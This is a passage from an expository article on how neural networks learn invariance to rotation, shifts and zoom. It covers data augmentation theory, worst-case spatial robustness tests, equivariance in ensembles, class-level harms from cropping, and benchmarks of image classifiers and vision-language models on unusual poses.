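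Pooling over positions gives no such guarantee for rotation. In the tests on pairs of digits, networks with this pooling still made very small errors on a missing rotation, and the formula predicted their errors less well than those of other designs. Perin and Deny suggest that these networks can detect small local patterns that rotated copies share. When the filters did not overlap, the network misclassified some pairs.

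The theory does not directly cover zoom. Its proof needs a transformation that returns to its starting point, as a full turn or a cyclic shift does. The paper's appendix extends the theory to every finite group of transformations, but repeated enlargement never returns an image to its original size. The general argument about fixed similarities does not depend on this property, so a very wide network should have the same difficulty with a missing size, though the paper has no formula for how large the error would be.

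### From common classes to rare ones

Outside such experiments, the missing views usually belong to rare classes. A collection may have thousands of pictures of one animal and only five of another. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network applies the invariances it learned from common classes to rare ones.

They used Kuzushiji-49, which contains handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed pictures until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. In one version, they rotated each remaining picture once by a random angle. In a second, they changed the brightness of the background, and in a third, they thickened or thinned the strokes. Each transformation worked the same way for every class. They built 30 training sets per version, each with a different order of classes from common to rare,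 so that the results would not depend on which characters were rare.

To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues compared the network's probabilities for a test picture x with those for a transformed copy x′:

E[ Σⱼ P(j|x) log( P(j|x) / P(j|x′) ) ]

P(j|x) is the probability of class j, and E is the average over pictures and transformations. The result is 0 if the probabilities never change. A picture whose two class probabilities were 90% and 10% before the transformation and 50% each after it would contribute about 0.37.

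For all three transformations, the networks were less invariant on classes with fewer training examples. A network could be nearly invariant to rotation for common characters but sensitive to it for rare ones.

Because small classes have fewer original characters as well as fewer angles, Zhou and colleagues also built training sets in which every class had the same number of originals and larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies. The trend remained, so the variety of transformations within a class mattered more than the number of different characters.

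Showing the rare classes more often late in training helped somewhat but did not remove the gap, since it repeats the same few images and adds no new angles.

A network could nevertheless learn the regularity from the data. Zhou and colleagues trained a second network, without class labels, to produce varied versions of a picture. It learned changes of background and stroke thickness mainly from the common characters and could apply them to the rare ones. They then trained the classifier on these versions as well as the original pictures. In the strongest set-up for stroke thickness, this raised the classifier's accuracy, averaged over classes, from 50.4% to 56.8%. Applying the true transformation instead raised it to 60.4%.

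Zhou and colleagues did not try this method on rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate pictures. The method made the classifier less invariant on the largest classes, where imperfect copies did more harm than good. It brought no improvement on iNaturalist, an image collection covering 8,142 species.

### When invariance does reach new classes

In other experiments, ordinary networks carried an invariance over to new objects. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, placed pictures 50 pixels wide on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels. They first trained VGG16 on handwritten letters in all positions, then retrained it on digits that always appeared at the left edge. VGG16 has fully connected layers, so its architecture does not guarantee invariance to shifts, but the retrained network recognised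 the digits across the whole canvas with 96.8% accuracy.

They also compared a network's internal features for the same object at different positions, using an index where 0 means the features are no more alike than those of two different objects and 1 means they are identical. Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. After training on one collection in all positions, networks averaged 0.83 on other collections.

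But in the same paper, VGG16 failed a test much like Perin and Deny's. It trained simultaneously on 25 letters across the whole canvas and on the letter Z only in the upper right quarter. It never recognised a Z outside that quarter. When 1, 10 or 20 letters had appeared across the whole canvas, the result was the same for the restricted letters.

The difference probably comes from what the training data imply about positions where a class never appeared. When 25 letters appear everywhere and Z appears only in one corner, "anything outside this corner is not a Z" is a correct rule for the training set, and training rewards the network for using it. When all the digits appear at the left edge, training gives the network no reason to prefer one digit over another elsewhere. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, a network trained with no letters in the upper right quarter recognised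 letters there some of the time, and a few letters nearly always. When other letters filled that quarter during training, the network recognised each letter only in the places where it had seen that letter.

Perin and Deny's training set has the same property, since none of its upright pictures is a 5. Their result therefore shows that the evidence from the other nine digits does not overcome the association between being upright and not being a 5. The network's features may still contain something general about rotation.

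Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, extended the work to changes of size, rotation and viewpoint. They trained seven convolutional networks on computer-generated objects from ten classes and tested them on ten new classes. In each trial, they used a network's features to pick which of five transformed objects was the same as a target object, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The networks reached about 90% for size, rotation and position, and about 70% for viewpoint. Training on only five objects per class, 50 in total, worked as well as training on hundreds.

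Each invariance needed its own training, except that training on brightness helped with contrast and vice versa. Training on shifted objects, for example, did not help with resized or rotated ones. The tests used the same range of sizes as the training, so they show invariance only for new objects at familiar sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg's experiments with digits showed that it is hard to extend invariance beyond the sizes used in training.

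Invariant features also do not guarantee invariant labels. A network needs further training to name a new object, and that training can damage the features. In the earlier paper, several networks learned to recognise computer-made objects anywhere on the canvas, with at least 95% accuracy in almost every case. After being retrained on the same objects at one position, the networks averaged 79.6% accuracy across the canvas.

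### Whether real networks escape the theory

Perin and Deny's theory assumes that the kernel k stays fixed, but in networks of ordinary width it does not. Fort and colleagues found in 2020 that the kernel changes rapidly during the first few passes through the data, in a way that suits the task. If training on nine rotating digits could raise the similarity between rotated copies of every digit, it would raise d in the four-picture example and lower the error.

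Perin and Deny reply that the networks in their experiments were free to change in this way and still failed. Perceptrons, convolutional networks and transformers of ordinary width, trained with standard methods, behaved much as the fixed-kernel theory predicts. But they do not rule out that networks could learn such symmetries if they had different starting weights, had deeper designs or were trained on other data, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

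The features in Biscione and Bowers's networks changed during training. The networks' index for new objects rose from below 0.2 to 0.83, which could not happen in an infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel. The theory therefore seems to describe the missing-pose experiment well, but not everything that training does to a network's features.

A more recent result suggests that learning features is not sufficient either, and that generalisation also depends on which examples are missing from the training set. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studies kernel methods whose measure of similarity adapts during training, using data with reflection symmetries. The methods did not generalise when they were trained only on complete mirror pairs and tested on the points that the reflection leaves unchanged. They did generalise when some training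 examples were removed and their mirror partners kept, but not when complete pairs were removed.

Another objection is that deep networks are known to prefer simple functions, and "turning a digit does not change it" is a simple rule. Perin and Deny answer that most studies of this preference define simple as smooth. A smooth function can still classify a digit differently once it is rotated, because an upside-down 4 can be closer in pixels to a 6 than to an upright 4. They accept that a learner that looked for the shortest description of the data might find the rule, but note that there has been little progress towards building one.

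One alternative is to give the network a part that represents the transformation. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained a small network on MNIST digits with noisy checkerboard backgrounds, leaving out the 9 because it resembles a rotated 6. The training images were rotated by up to 72 degrees in either direction, in 36-degree steps. An ordinary version of the network became much less accurate beyond that range.

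The modified version has a matrix φ that represents one step of rotation. During training, the network receives two views of the same digit and the number of steps each was turned. It converts each view into a list of 70 values, applies the inverse of φ once for every step that view was turned, and learns to make the two results match. If φ represents 36 degrees correctly, applying it five times represents 180 degrees, even though no training picture was turned that far.

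The network is not given the angle at test time, so it tries every possible number of steps and compares the results with stored examples whose angles are known. The closest matches determine the angle, and the network then classifies the digit as if it were upright. Accuracy stayed nearly constant over the full circle, and was almost as steady when the network had to learn φ. The same approach worked for shifts, including diagonal ones after training on only horizontal and vertical shifts.

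This is non-local generalisation from a limited range of examples, but unlike ordinary training, it requires someone to supply the number of steps for each training picture. Accuracy also fell somewhat outside the training range, and no theory yet guarantees how far φ remains correct. According to Dinh and Deny, nobody has yet shown that such methods work outside the training range on large collections of complex pictures.

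## Data augmentation: what it repairs and what it leaves

Most classifiers have no part that represents rotation or zoom, so they rely on data augmentation, which works with any network and any transformation a program can carry out. But the invariance it produces has limits, some of which follow from the loss that augmented training minimises.

### An average over transformed pictures

Let L(θ, x) be the loss (the training error) of a network with weights θ on a labelled picture x. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over the n training pictures small:

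R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ)

With augmentation, the software draws a random transformation g from a chosen distribution each time it uses a picture. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that training then minimises

R̄(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_g[ L(θ, gxᵢ) ]

Here E_g is the average over transformations, weighted by how often the software draws them. Each training step uses one random version of a picture instead of computing this average, but the resulting changes to the network's weights are, on average, the same as those the full average would give.

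If every transformation in the family is equally likely, the inner average is the average loss over the picture's orbit. A picture and its rotated copy have the same orbit, so it no longer matters which of the two is in the training set.

This reduces the effect of chance. A training set is a random sample, so the average loss on it differs from the average over all pictures of the same kind. Chen and colleagues split the variance of the loss into two parts:

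Var(L) = Var(orbit average of L) + average of Var(L within an orbit)

Suppose there are only two dogs, and each appears equally often large and small. The network's loss is 0.2 and 0.6 on the first dog's two pictures, and 0.4 and 1.2 on the second dog's. The variance of these four numbers is 0.14. The orbit averages are 0.4 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.04. The remaining 0.10 comes from how the loss varies with size within each orbit.

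Augmentation replaces the loss on each picture with the average loss over its orbit, the set of its transformed versions. This removes the 0.10 that comes from variation within orbits and leaves the mean loss at 0.6. The remaining 0.04 comes from differences between the dogs, and only pictures of more dogs can reduce its effect.

The benefit should therefore be greatest when training pictures are scarce. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without random crops and mirror images. Augmentation raised accuracy, especially when they used only half the training pictures.

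### When the transformation changes the distribution

The variance result assumes that transforming the pictures leaves their distribution unchanged. For example, a rotated bird must be as common as an upright one and still be a bird. Microscope slides of tissue roughly meet this condition for rotation, since a slide has no natural top. Photographs do not meet it for zoom, because zooming can produce pictures that rarely occur in the dataset. Almost all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for instance, are close-ups, so shrunken ones are rare.

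An example adapted from the same paper shows how augmentation can go wrong. A statistician wants to estimate the mean of a bell curve from a single observation, 3. If the curve is symmetric about zero, −3 was equally likely, so the statistician may add it to the data. The estimate is then 0, which is the true mean. But if the true mean is 3, adding the mirror image of every observation still gives an estimate of 0, however many real observations there are.

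When the transformations only approximately preserve the data distribution, averaging over the transformed versions of each image still reduces variance but introduces a bias. Chen and colleagues bound this bias by a measure of the distance between the original and transformed distributions. Augmentation can therefore harm performance if the transformed pictures differ too much from the real ones. Azulay and Weiss similarly warn that guaranteeing invariance for every possible input may reduce accuracy where photographers have strong habits. If one breed usually appears in close-up and another at a distance, an animal's size in the picture is evidence about its breed, which a network invariant to size cannot use.

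Zoom also has no natural uniform distribution. Software can sample angles uniformly from a full turn, but it can't sample sizes uniformly from zero to infinity. Someone has to choose a range of sizes, so the average covers only that part of the orbit. In Jansson and Lindeberg's tests with digits, training on a range of sizes did not help with sizes outside it.

### 36,000 versions of each picture

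Even a limited range contains a great many versions. Ten zoom levels, ten horizontal and ten vertical shifts, and 36 rotations give

10 × 10 × 10 × 36 = 36,000

versions of each picture. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that makes 1.8 billion. A network that trains for 90 passes, with one random version of each picture per pass, receives at most 90 of the 36,000, or 0.25%. Drawing every version of a picture at least once would take about 400,000 passes on average. Ten levels of brightness would multiply the number of versions by ten again.

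A network does not need to train on every transformed version of an image if it can learn from one version how to treat others. Perin and Deny's networks recognised a missing pose once the training angles were close enough together. How much augmentation helps therefore depends on how far this learned tolerance extends.

Azulay and Weiss tested this by training three ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first without augmentation. For the second, they shrank each training picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a black background. For the third, they enlarged each picture and cropped it at random. They measured how often a one-pixel shift changed each network's prediction.

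Each augmented network became more stable mainly on pictures prepared in the same way as its training pictures. Both kinds of augmentation move the content around the frame, so a network that had learned translation invariance in general should have become stable on both kinds of picture. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that the networks had learned this.

The learned tolerance can depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as how software fills the gaps that rotating or shifting a picture leaves at its edges. It can fill them with black or with a mirror image of the content. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that networks trained with one filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. Choosing the filling at random for each training picture largely solved the problem, but developers have to notice that the filling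 matters before they can apply this fix.

Augmentation changes a network's internal features as well as its answers. *SEIS* (2026) trained ResNets on the CIFAR-100 image dataset with and without random combinations of shifts, rotations and similar changes. A score for how well the features preserve geometric information was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without. But *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that vision models are less equivariant on test pictures than on training pictures, and that this gap grows for pictures from other sources.

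### Training on the worst of several versions

Engstrom and colleagues searched for the rotation and shift that would make a network fail. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all, and counted a picture as correct only if the network labelled it correctly under every one.

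The table compares standard training, training with random rotations and shifts from the same range, and training on the worst of ten random versions.

| Collection and training | Unchanged pictures | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random changes | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, worst of ten | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
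| CIFAR-10, random changes | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random changes | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Ordinary augmentation almost solved the problem on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it made the network reliable under a single random change, but for many pictures the search still found a combination of changes that caused an error. On ImageNet, it hardly improved the worst case and lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by ten percentage points.

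Standard ImageNet training already includes random crops, which help. Without them, worst-case accuracy was only 16.5%. Content pushed out of the frame does not explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on pictures padded with black so that nothing was lost, and the standard CIFAR-10 network still scored only 6.6%.

Training against small changes in pixel values, the usual defence against adversarial examples, did not help. On MNIST, worst-case accuracy was 1.2% for a network trained this way and 26.0% for the standard network. A rotation changes many pixel values by far more than this training allows for.

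In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had already called random augmentation statistically inefficient because the deformed copies of a picture are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training. Once a network handles most versions of a picture, it learns little from most random copies. They suggested choosing examples based on the network's current mistakes, as in the established practice of training on hard cases.

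Training on the worst of ten versions does this. Suppose a network fails on 2% of a picture's versions. A single random version finds a failure with a probability of 2%, but among ten versions the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The software runs the network on all ten versions and adjusts the weights only for the one with the highest loss. As the network improves, training shifts to the versions that still produce a high loss.

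On ImageNet, this raised worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 52.8% without reducing accuracy on unchanged pictures. It also made training take about six times as long, because each picture needed ten runs through the network instead of one, though still only one calculation of the weight changes. Trying all 775 combinations at every step would be far too slow.

Following the slope of the loss is usually an efficient way to find pixel changes that fool a network. It works poorly for rotations and shifts because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and position vary. On CIFAR-10, a 200-step search of this kind left the standard network with 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random rotations and shifts of each image reduced it to 20.1%.

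Engstrom and colleagues also had the trained network label several random versions of each test picture, then took the majority vote. Combined with worst-of-ten training, this raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. A large gap remains on ImageNet, even for the kinds of change used in training. The tests did not include zoom. Adding ten zoom levels would raise the number of combinations from 775 to 7,750.

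### Why an average of networks can be invariant when each one is not

Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that augmentation can produce exact equivariance even on pictures unlike any in the training set. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, found that networks trained with augmentation quickly lose their invariance on such pictures. These results can both be true because the proof applies to an ensemble, the average output of many networks that start from different random weights, while the experiment tested single networks.

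A network with two weights shows the difference. It takes pictures with two pixels, a and b, and computes w₁a + w₂b. The transformation swaps the pixels. The only training picture is (1, 1), with a target output of 1. Swapping its pixels leaves it unchanged, so the training set already contains every version of it.

Suppose the weights start at 0.9 and 0.3, so the output is 1.2. Training lowers both by the same amount, to 0.8 and 0.2, which makes the output exactly 1. The network now fits its training data perfectly, but it isn't invariant to the swap, because it gives 0.8 for the new picture (1, 0) and 0.2 for the swapped picture (0, 1).

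A network that starts at 0.3 and 0.9 ends at 0.2 and 0.8, so it makes the opposite mistake. The two networks' outputs average 0.5 for both pictures. If the starting weights are random, each pair of outputs is as likely as the same pair swapped, so the differences cancel when averaged over all starts.

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, prove that the same happens in large non-linear networks. If the distribution of starting weights and the training data are both symmetric, the distribution of weights stays symmetric throughout training. The average output of the ensemble is therefore equivariant at every stage, including before training.

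Gerken and Kessel start from the neural tangent kernel's formula for the average prediction of infinitely wide networks, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). For fully connected networks, applying the same rotation to both pictures leaves their similarity k unchanged, so

f(gx) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(gx, xᵢ) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, g⁻¹xᵢ)

With full augmentation, g⁻¹xᵢ is also a training picture, with the same label as xᵢ and, by symmetry, the same coefficient. The sum therefore contains the same terms in a different order, as in the proof for global pooling. The argument does not depend on what x shows, so it holds even if x is random noise.

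The assumptions differ as follows.

| | Gerken and Kessel | Nordenfors and Flinth | Moskalev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Proof | Proof | Experiment |
| What they study | Average over all starting weights | Average over all starting weights and random choices in training | Single networks |
| Size of network | Infinitely wide | Any | Five layers, 128 units wide |
| Transformations | A finite group, with every version in the training set | A compact group, such as all rotations, with full or random augmentation | Four rotations or three cyclic shifts, drawn at random |
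| Condition on the design | Convolutional, fully connected and some other layers | Transforming any allowed set of weights gives another allowed set | Fully connected layers |
| Invariance far from the training data | Exact | Exact | Fades quickly |

Moskalev and colleagues compared augmented networks with networks that had built-in rotation invariance, using MNIST digits without the 9. With four rotations, the augmented networks reached 94.0% accuracy and the invariant ones 94.6%. But when a digit was rotated, the augmented networks based their answers on different parts of it. The researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced each answer and rotated the maps back to the same orientation. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps' similarity was 0.17 for the augmented networks and 1.00 for the invariant ones. The augmented networks had apparently learned separate features for each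 orientation.

They then gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The networks trained with augmentation rapidly became less invariant after even a slight change, while those with built-in invariance kept it.

Directly penalising changes in the scores also kept the invariance stable, but it reduced accuracy on rotated digits to 87.9%. Moskalev and colleagues attribute this loss to the network becoming less sensitive to all changes in the picture. That makes its scores for a digit and its rotated copy more alike, but presumably also makes it less sensitive to the differences between digits.

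The experiments by Gerken and Kessel agree with this result. In a physics problem with 5 by 5 grids of values, rotating inputs far from the training set made the predictions of single networks vary by 82% of a typical correct value. The predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

In another test, they trained convolutional networks on clothing rotated to 16 angles and then showed them handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 networks gave an average of 15.2 of a digit's 16 versions the same label as the unrotated digit. A single augmented network averaged 12.8, and a network with built-in rotation equivariance averaged 15.1. The built-in equivariance was not quite exact because rotating a pixel grid requires interpolation. All the methods had roughly the same total number of weights.

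The theorems about ensembles apply to the average over infinitely many networks. By Gerken and Kessel's bound, halving a finite ensemble's deviation from that average takes about four times as many networks. An invariant ensemble can also be wrong. In the two-pixel example, it gives 0.5 for both new pictures, whatever the right answer is.

Neither theorem covers zoom, because zooms do not form a finite or compact group. Zoom also breaks the condition that Nordenfors and Flinth place on the design, because an enlarged three-by-three filter no longer fits into three-by-three weights.

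Averaging a single network's outputs over all transformed versions of the test picture makes it exactly invariant. In an experiment with 12 rotations and 400 training examples, *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that a network trained with augmentation failed to reach a target that a network with built-in invariance met. When the augmented network also averaged its outputs over the 12 rotated versions, it matched the other network. The two methods are the same computation when the underlying network and training are the same. Jansson and Lindeberg's scale-channel network does something similar for zoom when it averages over resized copies.

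### Crops that change the label

The standard random crop makes objects larger in training than in testing. It can also remove the labelled object or leave only a part that belongs to another class. For example, a small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". Such crops change the relation between pictures and labels, which violates the assumption of the variance result.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that strong augmentation can lower accuracy on particular classes while raising the average. On ImageNet, accuracy on some classes fell by as much as 20% compared with milder augmentation. They tried to prevent this by augmenting only the classes that benefited, but accuracy on the other classes still fell.

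*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) explains how cropping training pictures can make a network less accurate on some classes. ImageNet has separate classes for cars and wheels. A crop of a car picture may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to mislabel some pictures from the wheel class as cars. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped does not help, because the misleading examples come from the car pictures.

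Researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with different minimum crop sizes and compared their accuracy class by class. Part of the apparent harm from cropping came from the labels. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects or fit more than one class, but the original labels allow only one answer. On the 50 classes that lost the most accuracy, the drop was 5% with the original labels and only 1% when every plausible label counted as correct.

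In an extreme case, the barn spider class, accuracy measured against the original labels fell from 63% to 47% when the minimum crop shrank from 70% of the picture to 8%. When any plausible label counted as correct, the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy, so the network had probably switched to another label that also fitted many of the pictures.

Some of the harm was real, since 37 classes still lost more than 4% accuracy under the more generous labels, compared with 83 under the original ones. Kirichenko and colleagues then changed the augmentation of the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as cars, which raised accuracy on the harmed classes by 2.5%.

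Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed that their findings on crops also hold for changes of colour and for a method that blends two pictures and their labels. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) also studies such blending. Similarly, a zoom range that suits one class may be wrong for another, because a close-up of a keyboard can look like a picture of a single key.

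### Augmentation and built-in equivariance at equal cost

A network with built-in equivariance does not have to learn the symmetry from examples, but each training step may take more computation. A fair comparison with data augmentation should therefore give both approaches the same amount of computation. The most careful comparisons so far use three-dimensional data, where the symmetries are exact.

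In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two types of transformer to predict how solid objects move and collide. Given the objects' positions at two moments, each had to predict their positions at the next. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had built-in equivariance to rotations, shifts and reflections in space.

In the first experiment, the supply of training data was practically unlimited. The budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and at every budget the equivariant network's error was about half that of the ordinary one. The ordinary network's best error fell roughly as

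C^(−0.268)

where C is the amount of computation. By this formula, it would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. Augmentation would not have helped here, because the networks saw each example only once and the fresh examples already came in all orientations.

The second experiment fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and limited the amount of data, so the networks had to reuse examples. Without augmentation, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. With augmentation and thousands of passes through a small data set, it did equally well. Augmentation can therefore make up for a shortage of data if there is enough computation to reuse the examples many times.

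The equivariant network's advantage at equal computation depends on how one measures computation. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two networks with the same count could differ in training time by a factor of up to ten. Ordinary transformers run very efficiently on current hardware, so the advantage could shrink or disappear in practice. Their largest compute budget was also about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

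*Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with different amounts of built-in symmetry on molecules, three-dimensional shapes and human motion. Networks with more symmetry did better when that symmetry matched the task. Giving the less constrained networks more capacity narrowed the gap but did not close it.

They also show that built-in symmetry fails when the right answer depends on an object's orientation. A fully invariant network cannot represent that dependence, just as it could not tell a 6 from a 9. Supplying the orientation as an additional input solved this problem and consistently improved results. Augmentation can easily handle such exceptions by leaving out the rotations that change the label.

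Data augmentation can give more accurate results than built-in equivariance when training data are scarce, even though this is where equivariance would be expected to help most. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared an equivariant version of a network with one trained using augmentation on a collection of small molecules. The equivariant version improved faster as the training set grew, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate with few examples.

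For images, the results are mixed. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites a study by Quiroga and colleagues that found no advantage for equivariant convolutional networks in image classification. For spherical images, the result seems to depend on the task. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) reports that large networks with enough augmentation classify these images as well as equivariant networks do. But Gerken and colleagues found in 2022 that equivariant networks were significantly better at marking which parts of a spherical image belong to which object. Larger networks and more data narrowed the gap without closing it. In this task the output must rotate with the image, so the network has to learn how every part of the output moves, whereas a classifier only has to keep one label the same.

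## Whether very large training sets close the gap

Developers can enlarge a training set by making new pictures from old ones, which is called data augmentation, or by collecting more photographs. The largest collections now hold billions. Some argue that collections this large show objects at so many sizes, positions and angles that a network trained on them needs no built-in invariance.

Shifman and Weiss quote two statements of this argument. Radford and colleagues, who built CLIP, wrote that training on large, general collections promotes more robust systems. Gunasekar, who used augmentation to make networks more robust to shifts, suggested that with enough data, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors". Model priors are assumptions built into a network's design, for example through convolution.

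### What the argument needs

A very large training set can close the gap only if it contains the relevant variation. A billion photographs surely show dogs at more sizes than ImageNet does, but they still reflect photographers' habits, and few people photograph a bus from below. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that developers would need a very large number of pictures of objects in unusual poses. Such pictures are hard to gather on the scale of the 300 million used to train one of the best networks of the time.

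The network also has to learn from this variation to tolerate changes in size. It could learn either a general rule about size or many separate facts about familiar things, such as what a small dog looks like. With a very large training set, the separate facts might be enough, because nearly every image people show the network resembles one in the set.

Failures that persist on unfamiliar content would therefore be evidence against the idea that data alone teaches a general rule. Failures on ordinary photographs would be evidence against even the modest version of that idea, and some exist. OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion captioned pictures, changes its label for about 15% of ImageNet test pictures under at least one shift of a single pixel.

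A direct test would train the same network on increasingly large datasets. Most of the evidence instead comes from checking whether systems trained on very large datasets still fail.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and networks on the same 147 pictures. The pictures showed computer models of 51 everyday objects, upright and in unusual poses, without a background. For each picture, they chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

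| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The best of the five classifiers, SWAG, had trained on 3.6 billion pictures. It scored 70.1% on the unusual poses, only three points above the average. All five classifiers scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were only 10 degrees from their usual pose, so the artificial look of the pictures does not explain the failures.

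The choice of pictures and labels favoured people somewhat. Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, and they took the wrong labels from its guesses. But on the poses that EfficientNet recognised, SWAG reached only 82%, while people were nearly perfect.

The two Gemini models matched people, which is good evidence that a trained system can handle common objects in odd poses. Nobody outside Google knows exactly why. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can compare each of the two labels with the picture before choosing, and that Gemini's training data may have been different. Having the labels cannot be enough by itself, because Claude 3 Opus also had them and scored 45.8%.

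People needed time to recognise objects in unusual poses. When a flickering pattern replaced the picture after 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on these poses fell to about the level of the classifiers. Older experiments found that people take longer to name an object the further it is from upright. An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of computation on every picture, whereas signals in the brain can travel back and forth between areas for as long as the viewer keeps looking.

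The networks tended to get the same pictures wrong, and people made different mistakes from them even when they had little time to look. All five classifiers called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of the stretcher's thin legs, but most people recognised it after 40 milliseconds.

### Unfamiliar shapes at new sizes

These were everyday objects, which any large collection contains. Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, used unfamiliar shapes instead. They showed a Korean letter for 33 milliseconds to people who knew no Korean, then flashed either the same letter or a different one, often at another size. The viewers had to say whether the two letters were the same.

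Changing the size tenfold made no significant difference. Average accuracy stayed above 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The flashes were too short for eye movements, so viewers could not compensate by looking again.

Han and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits of many sizes and compared its internal features for pairs of Korean letters. When the size changed, the network did better than chance but significantly worse than people. A network that pools over several centred crops, much like Jansson and Lindeberg's foveated design, came closer to human accuracy.

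The results for changes of position were the opposite. People often failed to recognise a small letter only one degree from the centre of their gaze, while the convolutional network did about equally well at every distance. Human vision seems to tolerate changes of size at a glance but to rely on eye movements to handle changes of position.

Han and colleagues allow that the human tolerance may develop through experience rather than being innate. Their viewers had seen other letters at many sizes all their lives, while their network had seen only ten digits. A network trained on billions of pictures might have done better.

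### Matching rotated and resized characters

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, April 2026) applies a similar test to vision-language models. Its benchmark, SERGE, pairs a picture with a rotated or shrunken copy of either that picture or a different one. The model has to determine whether the two match, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Some pairs are photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches from seven categories, such as dogs and guitars. Others are handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, which covers 50 scripts, including Greek, Latin, Glagolitic and a few invented for fiction.

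| Model | Rotated photographs | Rotated Omniglot characters | Shrunken printed Latin letters | Shrunken Omniglot characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | 76.5% | 99.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 75.1% | 98.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.7% | 54.2% | 99.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.6% | 56.6% | 98.8% | 77.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% on shrunken photographs. Nine people took the rotation test on a sample of characters that included Armenian and Malayalam, and they got every pair right, taking two to three seconds per pair.

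The models in the table were right about 97% of the time or more when they compared Omniglot characters of the same size and orientation. The choice of angles does not explain the gap between photographs and characters either. Qiu and colleagues rotated the photographs by quarter turns and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, but when they used 10 to 90 degrees for the photographs too, Gemini scored 94.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 98.9%.

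### The bias towards "no"

In this test, accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of matching pairs that the model accepts and the share of other pairs that it rejects. For Gemini on rotated Omniglot characters,

(54.3% + 98.7%) / 2 = 76.5%

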